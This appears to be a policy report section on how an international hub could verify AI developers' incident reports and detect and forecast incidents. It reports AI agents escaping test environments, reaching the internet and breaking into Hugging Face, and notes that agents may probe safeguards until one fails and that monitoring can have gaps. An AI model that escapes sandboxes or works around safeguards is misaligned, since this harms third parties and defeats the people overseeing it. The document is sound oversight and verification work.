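| Check | Is the report true? | Is it complete? | Were other incidents left out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for contradictions | Catches careless errors | Catches obvious gaps | No help |
| Comparing it with other parties' records | Yes, for what they could see | Partly | Only if someone else noticed |
| Written questions | Only if evidence backs the answers | Partly | Weak evidence |
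| Attestation | Yes, if the assessor chose the records | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the assessor may search further |
| Log commitments | Rules out later editing | Rules out later deletion | Only for activity in the log |
| Statistical queries | Yes, for counts | Partly | Yes, for activity in the log |

### Contradictions, outside records and written questions

An analyst can start by checking whether the report contradicts itself. Suppose the developer writes that three employees read 40,000 old test transcripts in two eight-hour days. That leaves about four seconds per transcript, so either software did most of the reading or most of the transcripts went unread. A contradiction proves that something in the report is wrong, though it may be an honest mistake in an early draft. Consistency is only weak evidence that the report is true, because a careful liar would check the numbers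 too.

Other parties' records are harder to fake. The software library can count the machines that installed the package, and the machines' owners can look for signs of what it did. The developer's cloud provider may be able to list the outside addresses that the test machines contacted, with the times and the amount of data. If the library's log contains 19 installations and the developer reported 15, the hub knows that four are missing from the report. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations in much the same way.

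A cloud provider's records may be incomplete, because it usually can't read encrypted traffic and may delete its logs after a few weeks. A developer with its own data centre may not have an outside provider at all. A developer can also leave out some victims, so the hub should get the list of affected machines from the library. The hub has no right to demand that list, and would need the library's goodwill or a national authority's help.

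Written questions can fill some of the gaps. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts of it, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review.

The hub's questions should be specific. If it asks whether any other test machine reached the internet, the developer can truthfully reply that it isn't aware of any, even if nobody has looked. It is better to ask how many of the supplier's machines the developer used between January and March, how many of them it checked, and who checked them. The hub can then ask the supplier the same questions and compare the answers.

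An answer commits the developer to a specific claim that later evidence could contradict, though it doesn't prove anything by itself. A deadline stops the developer from waiting until the logs expire. If the developer misses the deadline, the hub can record the unanswered question in its alert or pass it to a regulator.

### Attestation by someone who has seen the records

A national authority or an outside assessor with access to the original logs could sign a statement that, for example, the package ran on 15 machines and the model did nothing else. The hub would get confirmation without storing any of the developer's secrets.

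The value of the assessor's signature depends on who chose the records. Suppose a developer has 10,000 old test runs, and 20 of them contain incidents that it hasn't reported. An assessor who reads 100 runs at random has only an 18% chance of finding any of the 20, and would have to read about 1,400 for a 95% chance. If the developer picks the 100 runs, the chance may be zero. In both cases, the assessor could truthfully report having reviewed 100 runs and found no incidents.

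Every attestation should state how many records exist, how many the assessor read, who selected them, and what the developer withheld. Even then, a national authority may want to protect a domestic company, and the assessor may be reading edited copies.

### Fixing a log before anyone knows it matters

Cryptographic commitments help detect edited copies of a log. Every night, the developer puts the day's log through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the log changes the fingerprint completely, and for a secure function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second log with the same fingerprint. The developer sends the fingerprint to the hub, which stores it with the date.

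If an incident comes to light months later, an assessor puts the developer's log through the same function. If the two fingerprints match, nobody has changed the log since that night. The hub never sees the log itself. (The developer should add some random characters before hashing, or an outsider could guess a short entry and test the guess.)

The developer can also prove that one entry belongs to the log without revealing the others. It computes a fingerprint for each entry, hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. For a log of a million entries, this takes 20 rounds. To prove that the log contains the run that published the package, the developer reveals that entry and 20 fingerprints totaling 640 bytes.

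But the log may have been false when the developer wrote it, and an agent on a machine without logging leaves no entry. The developer also has to start sending fingerprints before the incident. If it sends the first one on the day it reports the package, it has had weeks to edit the log.

A company can commit to an AI model as well as to a log. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a particular response. A hub could use such a proof to check, for example, a developer's claim that an incident came from an old version it had since withdrawn.

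Proving every response would be far too expensive. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at about 72 times the normal cost per GPU, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Proving only the responses in a single incident could be affordable, if the provider had kept the exact inputs. On one GPU, the prover handles about 110 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) a second, so 500 responses of 1,024 tokens each would take about 78 minutes and produce 9.4 GB of proofs. FlashProve's developers don't promise that their paper, formal protocol and running code all match. Valid proofs for the responses a provider disclosed also would not show whether it had withheld others.

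### Counting without handing over the data

A hub could also query the developer's data and receive only numbers. For example, it might ask how many test runs since January had connected to an address outside the test network. The developer would run an agreed program on its logs and send back the count, and no transcript would leave the company. This is the only remote check that routinely covers incidents nobody has reported.

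Even a count can expose one person's private information. If the number of users in a small town with signs of a mental health crisis rises from four to five on the day a new user joins, someone who sees both counts can easily guess that the new user is the fifth. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. In one common version, the chance that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is *e*^(−*εt*), where a smaller *ε* means more privacy. With *ε* = 0.5, about 95% of answers are within 6 of the true count.

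An error of 6 hardly matters in a count of 35,000 users, but with that error three incidents can't be told apart from none. The hub should therefore accept noisy counts of users' conversations and ask for exact counts of test runs, which usually don't involve users. It also has to accept a limit on the number of questions, because anyone who asked the same question 100 times could average the noise away.

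A dishonest developer could run the program on only some of its logs. Secure hardware might prevent this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and don't give either side access to sensitive data. The program could then compare the logs with their stored fingerprints before counting anything. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

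Queries cannot count events that the developer's systems never recorded. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside testing found OpenAI's own monitoring incomplete. Even an honest developer may therefore omit incidents from its report.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies began letting outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR in October. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

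The terms vary widely. The table lists METR's terms at Anthropic, from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*; the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*; and Apollo's terms, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Access | Publication | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
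| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
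| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests and many old transcripts | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions | No published results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

These restrictions limit what outside evaluators can check or disclose about an incident. Without customer data, METR could check a report of a break-in during a test but not a claim that users were harmed. Transluce cannot disclose information about internal models, for which outsiders have the fewest other sources.

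METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. As thezvi points out, none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,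 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026), Apollo's head of research complains that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite finding.

There is better evidence that an assessor with enough access can correct a company's account. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic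 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish publicly acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

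Investigators also have limited time. Three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

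### Could an international hub rely on these assessors?

A hub could probably rely on researchers to confirm a specific fact, such as the date a model first reached the internet. It should not treat their silence as proof that nothing else happened, because most of them are studying how models behave in training and tests, and nobody has asked them to audit incident reports.

The companies also choose their assessors. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations but depends on developers for access to their models. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and an assessor at the lowest level needs the company's approval to publish. A hub should give little weight to a favourable report from that level, because the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

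Disagreements over redactions also stay inside the company. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives Transluce's full report. A hub would need similar access, or at least a contract clause letting the assessor answer its questions with "confirmed", "contradicted" or "not allowed to say", since even the last answer would be useful.

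Using the same assessor for several developers would make their answers easier to compare. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A hub could ask for the same arrangement after an incident that affects several developers, although a mistake in the assessor's method would affect every company's result.

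Assessors would also have to return to verify fixes, and a hub shouldn't close an alert based only on a developer's statement that it has fixed the problem. CNA reports that after the test of OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI told METR and its partner Redwood Research that it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### What inspections and chip-based checks would add

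If states allowed inspectors in, the inspectors could use methods that researchers have designed mostly to check compliance with limits on AI training. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking the computing that a party declares and showing that the party has no undeclared computing. The table shows what these methods could add for incidents and how ready they are, according to Baker and colleagues and to Scher and Thiergart.

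| Method | What it could add | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | A view of the original machines and records | Could start immediately, with permission to enter |
| Security features in AI chips | A record of each chip's work that is harder to falsify | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Differences between actual and declared work | Possible to add to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
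| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Unsolved technical problems; the analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Interviews | Incidents that staff remember and the records omit | Ready, but some people can lie undetected |

Chip-based records would address the main weakness of a log commitment, which is that the log may be false from the start. But Baker and colleagues study the use of thousands of chips over several months, and an incident can be much smaller. A test that uses eight chips for a day takes up 0.008% of that day's capacity in a data centre with 100,000 chips, which is too little for power meters with an error of even 1% to detect.

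Inspectors could miss such a test even under a strict treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would at first give them continuous physical access to chips in monitored facilities, but the draft would let anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, elsewhere. FlashProve ran a model with 400 billion parameters on eight such chips.

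Interviews would probably help most with incidents, and they need no new technology. An inspector could ask five engineers separately what happened on the night of a break-in and compare their answers. The engineers would have to feel safe talking, though. thezvi notes that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now say less to an inspector.

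### What silence means

Most of the time a hub will hear nothing from a developer. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of having a serious incident this year, and a 30% chance of reporting it if it does. Of 100 such developers, about 20 would have an incident and about 6 of those would report it.

| | Reports | Stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| No serious incident | 0 | 80 | 80 |
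| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Of the 94 silent developers, 14 have had an incident, so silence lowers the hub's estimate that a developer has had one only from 20% to about 15%. Developers would have to report about 79% of their serious incidents for silence to bring that estimate below 5%. Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help, because a company that has decided to keep quiet will probably still be quiet six months later.

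The hub learns much more from a search. If an assessor searches a silent developer's records with a method that would find 80% of serious incidents, and finds none, the chance that the developer has had one falls from 15% to about 3%. This assumes that unreported incidents are as easy to find as any others, which is optimistic if the developer has tried to hide them.

The hub could also ask every developer to sign a statement each quarter that it has had no serious incidents. Staying silent is easier than signing a false statement, especially where the law punishes false statements. If half of the 14 companies reported their incidents rather than sign, 87 companies would be left, of which 7 (about 8%) would have had an incident. A company that hasn't looked for incidents could still sign in good faith, so the statement should list the systems searched, the dates covered and the method used.

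## Detecting patterns and forecasting from pooled reports

Once a hub has checked reports from many developers, it can pool them and look for problems that no single developer would notice. The first step is to count the reports, though the count can mislead if the number of users is also changing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reports of dangerous medical advice from chatbots rise from 100 to 200 a year while the number of users rises from 50 million to 150 million. The reported rate has fallen by a third, from 2 per million users to about 1.3, even though the number of reports has doubled.

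### Why exposure matters as much as incidents

Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real case. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. No source reports this number, so they combined OpenAI's figures on suicidal users and on the quality of its models' responses with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. They estimated that conversations in which users sought this support tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to 33%.

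The estimate is shaky because it applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers. After allowing for errors in each number, Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59% chance that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 10% chance that harm per use rose. The data are otherwise inconclusive. Even if the improvement is real, 1.6 million more conversations went badly than the year before. Health services need the number of such conversations to plan for patients, although regulators need the rate to judge whether the models are getting safer.

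The unit used to calculate an incident rate can also change the apparent trend. Suppose a million people each use an AI agent for two hours a week, and a year later they each use it for ten. If weekly incidents rise from 20 to 60, the rate per user has tripled, but the rate per million agent hours has fallen from 10 to 6. For agents that work unattended, hours or actions are probably the better measure.

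Developers hold nearly all of this data, and they may not want competitors to see it. A hub could ask for a usage index instead, with January's usage set to 100. The index would let the hub track one developer's rate over time, but not compare rates between developers. The hub could also obtain totals through remote statistical queries.

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which exposure data are public, because California requires companies to report their test mileage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, divided 39 incidents from the AI Incident Database by the 23.4 million miles driven between December 2020 and November 2024, and found a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat and the rate per mile appeared to fall, although the fall could easily be chance. The mileage covers only California,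 but some of the incidents happened elsewhere. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, his slides for a US government workshop, McGregor (2026) proposes asking whether AI in general is getting safer on a "miles traveled basis".

For deliberate attacks, it is hard to find a measure of exposure comparable to miles driven. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

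### Correcting recent counts for late reports

The latest months nearly always look better than they were, because some reports haven't arrived yet. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving car incident and a report about it. A few very late reports raise that average. The curve they fitted implies that half the reports arrive within about 17 days, but nearly a fifth take more than six months. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day.

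If the delays are fairly stable, a hub can correct for them. This is called nowcasting, and epidemiologists use it to estimate current infections. The invented example below is set at the end of September. The hub knows from earlier years that half of a month's incidents reach it by the end of that month, 75% after one more month, 90% after two and all after three.

| Month of incident | Reported so far | Share that has usually arrived | Corrected count |
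|---|---|---|---|
| June | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| July | 72 | 90% | 80 |
| August | 66 | 75% | 88 |
| September | 50 | 50% | 100 |

The corrected counts suggest that incidents have risen by a quarter since June, although the raw counts have fallen by more than a third.

The September figure is the most useful but also the least reliable. If a new law with a shorter deadline means that 80% of September's reports have already arrived, the true count is about 63 and there is no rise. A search of old records causes the opposite problem, because it adds incidents that no correction based on normal delays would have accounted for, such as the January 2026 incident that Anthropic found in August. The hub should therefore record the dates of both the incident and the report, and publish a range for recent months. McGregor says nowcasting AI incidents is possible "but also super hard".

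### How drug regulators find signals

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete voluntary reports for decades. In 1968 the WHO set up a programme through which countries share reports of suspected side effects. Its database, VigiBase, now receives reports from more than 160 countries. About 80% concern medicines and 20% vaccines (*VigiBase*, 2026). By the end of 2025 it held 42.4 million reports, or 39.5 million excluding duplicates (Panajotovikj and Mestres, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, 2026).

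Most side effects never reach such a system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported to the authorities. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. The median was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, of which doctors and others had reported only 4%.

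The reports are also uneven. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that, excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines, 43.7% of VigiBase reports come from the Americas and 1.6% from the WHO's African region, a gap that remains after nearly 60 years of international cooperation. Changes in the law can also alter the mix of reports. After the EU changed its law in 2012, reports to its own database rose, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes the rise mainly to non-serious reports from patients and other people outside the health professions. Someone who looked only at the total might have thought that medicines had become more dangerous.

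Raw counts are also a poor way to compare drugs. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a veterinary commentary, notes that people filed 727 reports about paracetamol in 2024 and 10 about the painkiller meloxicam. Far more people take paracetamol, so the difference doesn't mean it is 70 times as dangerous.

Regulators work without the missing exposure data by comparing the reports on each drug with those on other drugs. If 10% of the reports on one drug mention liver damage, against 2% for other drugs, the drug may be damaging the liver, however many people take it. Under-reporting does not distort this comparison if it is similar for every drug and every kind of harm. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase for the WHO, screens the whole database in this way without deciding beforehand what to look for. *Paediatric safety signals identified in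 VigiBase* defines the result, a signal, as a hypothesis that a medicine may be causing an effect.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, applied one such measure to British reports, and it is easy to apply to AI as well. Suppose a hub holds 3,000 reports, 300 of them about one model, and its analysts want to know whether that model is unusually likely to give users false legal advice.

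| | False legal advice | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| All other models | 60 | 2,640 | 2,700 |

False legal advice makes up 10% of the reports on Model X (30/300) and 2.2% of the reports on the other models (60/2,700). The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, or 4.5. If Model X had the same share as the other models, it would have had about 7 reports of false legal advice instead of 30.

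*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual conditions for a signal: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Here the chi-square statistic is about 53 and the 95% range for the ratio is about 3 to 7, so the hub should investigate.

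The monitoring body should not announce that Model X is dangerous, because the ratio contains no exposure data and so can't measure risk. Suppose Model X has 300 million users and the other models have 200 million between them. Model X would then have 0.1 reports of false legal advice per million users, which is lower than the others' 0.3 despite its high ratio.

The ratio also depends on the other complaints about the same model. If the developer fixes an unrelated bug and 150 of the 270 other reports go away, the ratio doubles to 9, even though the legal advice hasn't changed. And if every model gives equally bad legal advice, the ratio stays near 1 and the hub doesn't detect the problem.

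The ratio also doesn't establish a cause. Model X might get more legal questions because lawyers prefer it, or a news story about one bad case might lead others to report theirs. Evans and colleagues' results give an idea of how common such explanations are. Their method produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. On closer inspection, they found that 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patient's disease, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. Someone has to read the individual reports before acting on a signal. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published studies omit this step and present the ratio as a risk.

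An AI hub would have far fewer reports. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. If these were spread evenly over 50 systems and 20 kinds of harm, each combination would have about 1.4 incidents, below the minimum of three. The hub could start with broader groups, such as all agents that can run code, and split them as reports accumulate.

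Pooled reports would also need to record how each failure happened. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the main AI incident collections have no explicit fields for how agents fail, and proposes required ones. With such a field, an analyst could see, for example, that agents from three developers keep misreading the same kind of permission, even though one deleted files, another sent emails and the third spent money.

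### Testing after every report

While the reporting ratio compares systems, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses individual complaints about a single system to test whether it harms some groups more than others. The paper compares each group's share of the complaints with its share of the system's users. If women over 65 are 5% of a lender's applicants but send 15% of the complaints, they are over-represented by a factor of 3.

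The difficulty is deciding when the evidence is strong enough. An analyst who runs an ordinary statistical test after every new complaint will sooner or later get a false alarm by luck. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which stay valid however often the analyst looks. One works like a series of bets:

1. The analyst picks a cut-off, such as double the group's share of users. For a group with 10% of users, that is 20% of complaints.
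2. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the next complaint will come from the group. With the largest bet the method allows, a complaint from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8 and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.8.
3. If the group sends exactly 20% of the complaints, these gains and losses cancel out on average. If it sends half of them, the stake grows by about 20% per complaint.
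4. The method flags the group when the stake passes a fixed limit. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, that is 290 (29/0.1), which the group in this example would reach after about 31 complaints.

The actual method starts with a smaller bet and adjusts it as complaints arrive, so it would take somewhat longer.

Dai and colleagues tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With a cut-off of double, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Researchers confirmed only in later studies that young men faced the highest risk. The comparison makes the test look slightly better than it is, because Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis.

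The second trial used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated the complaints. The aim was to find groups whose applications lenders had often rejected despite healthy finances. When financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the betting test needed 638 complaints on average at a cut-off of 1.2, and the flagged group's actual risk was 1.7 times the average. At a cut-off of 1.8, the test needed about 16,000 complaints. A faster but less strict test did badly in one setting, where the applicants with the weakest finances complained most and the group it flagged had only 1.05 times the average risk.

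The main weakness of inferring risk from complaints is that some groups complain more readily than others. If no group complains more than 25% more readily than average, a group that is over-represented among complaints by a factor of 1.75 faces at least 1.4 times the average risk (1.75/1.25). But the analyst has to assume the 25% figure, because the complaints alone aren't enough to estimate it.

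For AI, the method suits harms that people notice individually but can't recognise as a pattern. In the hypothetical case of the credit-scoring model that penalised certain postcodes, each applicant knows only about their own rejection, but a few hundred complaints might be enough to expose the pattern. A national authority would probably have to run the test, since the test requires the lender's figures on who applied. The hub could then alert other countries whose lenders use the same model.

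### Do the forecasts predict incidents or news?

Other safety-critical fields routinely forecast accidents, but Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of AI incidents as still nascent. The most prominent attempt so far grew out of an AI forecasting hackathon. In January 2026 its team published models, trained on the AI Incident Database, that project 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. They work as follows:

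1. The team counted incidents per year from the 1990s to 2025 and scaled up the incomplete final year.
2. A Poisson regression, a standard method for counting independent events, estimated the yearly growth factor. The team let growth change in 2021, when the counts began to climb, and gave recent years more weight.
3. A second model divided the total among seven types of risk. Malicious use, misinformation and failures of AI systems grow fastest.
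4. Thousands of simulated futures with slightly different assumptions would be one way to picture the last step, which produces a range meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten.

A 6-fold to 11-fold increase over five years means growth of 43% to 62% a year. The team tested the method by forecasting 2022 to 2024 as if it did not know the figures. The method did much better than a simple extension of the recent average in 2024, when incidents surged, but it did not do better every year. The team then used the errors from this test to set the width of the range, so the test is not independent evidence that the range is right.

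No one seems to have published a score comparing this or any other forecast of AI incidents with later outcomes. Atherton's quarterly counts, which group incidents by date of entry, allow a rough check.

| Quarter | New records | Expected at 43% a year | Expected at 62% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | Starting point | Starting point |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 110 | 114 |
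| February–April 2026 | 109 | 121 | 128 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 132 | 145 |

The last three quarters total 365, just inside the projected range of 363 to 387. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the projection, because a quarterly count of about 100 can easily be 20 too high or too low by chance, and an error that size in the starting quarter would shift the whole projection by a fifth.

Abraham and colleagues tested whether the database's counts rise and fall with real incidents. They chose self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision during testing within ten days. They compared these reports with the database's monthly counts from 2019 to early 2025 and found a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Shifting the database by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still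 be due to chance. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although California had at least one collision every month.

In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell almost to zero, but the database's count rose because the press was covering the story. The paper has some inconsistencies, such as counting 85 months in a period that contains 74, and the database covers more than California. Still, a correlation this low leaves little doubt that the database is a poor guide to how often these cars crash.

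So the January forecast mainly predicts how many incidents journalists will report and editors will record, and the team acknowledges that this doesn't cover all harm. It also notes that one person compiled about half of the database's reports, so a sixfold increase would need many more editors as well as more incidents. Publicity can also raise the count, because more news coverage gives the database more articles to collect. Abraham and colleagues describe how the database's blog post about deepfake fraud led to a *Guardian* headline about a "study" four days later.

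Car crashes may be an unusually hard test, since most are too minor for the news. For large break-ins or deaths, press coverage is probably closer to reality. A hub with developers' confidential reports and exposure data could make better forecasts than outsiders could, but it would first need several years of consistent reports. Even then, voluntary reports might not be enough. *The Agent Incident Registry* points out that NASA, after half a century of collecting aviation reports, warns that they can't be used to estimate how often a problem occurs or whether it has become more common.

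### Forecasting disasters that have not happened

Extending a trend works best for common events. Past reports provide very little information about the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Ten years without one are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk as high as 26%, because a risk of that size would still produce ten years without a disaster about 5% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, which is implausible when developers release more capable models every few months.

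**Near misses** provide more data. Suppose developers report 40 cases a year in which a single safeguard stopped an agent from damaging critical infrastructure, and tests show that this safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts. The yearly risk of damage is then about 4%, even though nothing has gone wrong. The failure rate is the weak point in this estimate, because an agent that keeps looking for a way around the safeguard may eventually find one, and the safeguard will then fail every time. A rise in reported near misses may also mean only that developers have become more honest.

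Near misses can serve as warnings even without calculations. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face, and a forecaster who knew this would have had good reason to raise the estimated chance of a break-in.

Capability measures can show that an incident has become possible before anyone has seen one. A forecast based on past attacks is fairly reliable while no model can complete a certain type of attack in tests, but past attacks are a poor guide once several models can. The tests don't measure how many people will attempt the attack or how well safeguards will hold.

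Experts can combine this evidence and account for changes that no database records, such as a company's plan to give agents access to bank accounts. Mengesha and colleagues propose asking experts for a plausible range when data is missing, and giving no estimate if the highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest. Abraham and colleagues used their own knowledge of the industry to interpret the self-driving car data, and identified when Waymo and Cruise expanded or stopped. But they did this years later, when those events were already well known.

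A hub should therefore record experts' forecasts in advance and score them. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an expert gives ten events a 20% chance each and two of them happen, the average score is 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Disasters are too rare to score anyone on, so the hub could ask about events that will be settled within months, such as whether at least two developers will report an escape from a test environment by June. Experts who do well on these questions may not be equally good at predicting catastrophes, but they will have shown some forecasting skill.

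### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hub builds a warning system for a serious type of incident that occurs in 0.5% of weeks. The system raises an alarm in 90% of weeks with an incident and 5% of weeks without one. Over 20,000 weeks of monitoring (for example, 200 developers for 100 weeks each), the results would be as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 90 | 10 | 100 |
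| No incident | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 18,915 | 20,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,085 alarms, about 8%, are real. There are so many quiet weeks that even the system's small error rate produces hundreds of false alarms. The same problem affects tolerance-based alerts and any other method of detecting rare events.

Making the system more sensitive barely helps. If it caught every incident, 9% of the alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share to 31%. Testing every alarm with a second method that is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes would raise it to about 62% of the alarms that pass both checks. The hub would then miss 19 of the 100 incidents instead of 10. One news-based system can't serve as the second check on another, because their mistakes would be related.

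Whether 8% is good enough depends on what an alarm leads to. Phoning a developer 12 times to catch one serious incident would be reasonable, but asking it to stop work 12 times would not, and after a few false alarms the developer would probably ignore the next request.

### The IMF–FSB Early Warning Exercise

International forecasters in finance face the same problem. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, the G20 asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the forerunner of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, to look for the next crisis. The IMF and FSB run an Early Warning Exercise twice a year. The IMF concentrates on economies and their links with finance, and the FSB on weaknesses in the financial system and its regulation.

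The exercise looks for unlikely but plausible events that would do great damage, and does not try to predict when a crisis will start. It separates underlying weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing, from the shocks that could turn them into a crisis. This makes sense because weaknesses build up slowly and show up in the data, while the shock may be impossible to foresee. Staff combine statistical indicators with the views of academics, investors and officials. They then present the main risks and possible responses to finance ministers and central bank governors in a closed meeting.

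An AI hub could use this approach to warn, for example, that five developers depend on the same test supplier, though it might not be able to predict which agent will escape. It would have less data to work with than the IMF, whose members are required by treaty to supply economic data.

The exercise's findings are confidential, so outsiders can't check how many of its warnings came true or which crises it missed. Confidentiality lets ministers discuss a country's weak banks frankly, and publishing the findings might start the panic the exercise is meant to prevent.

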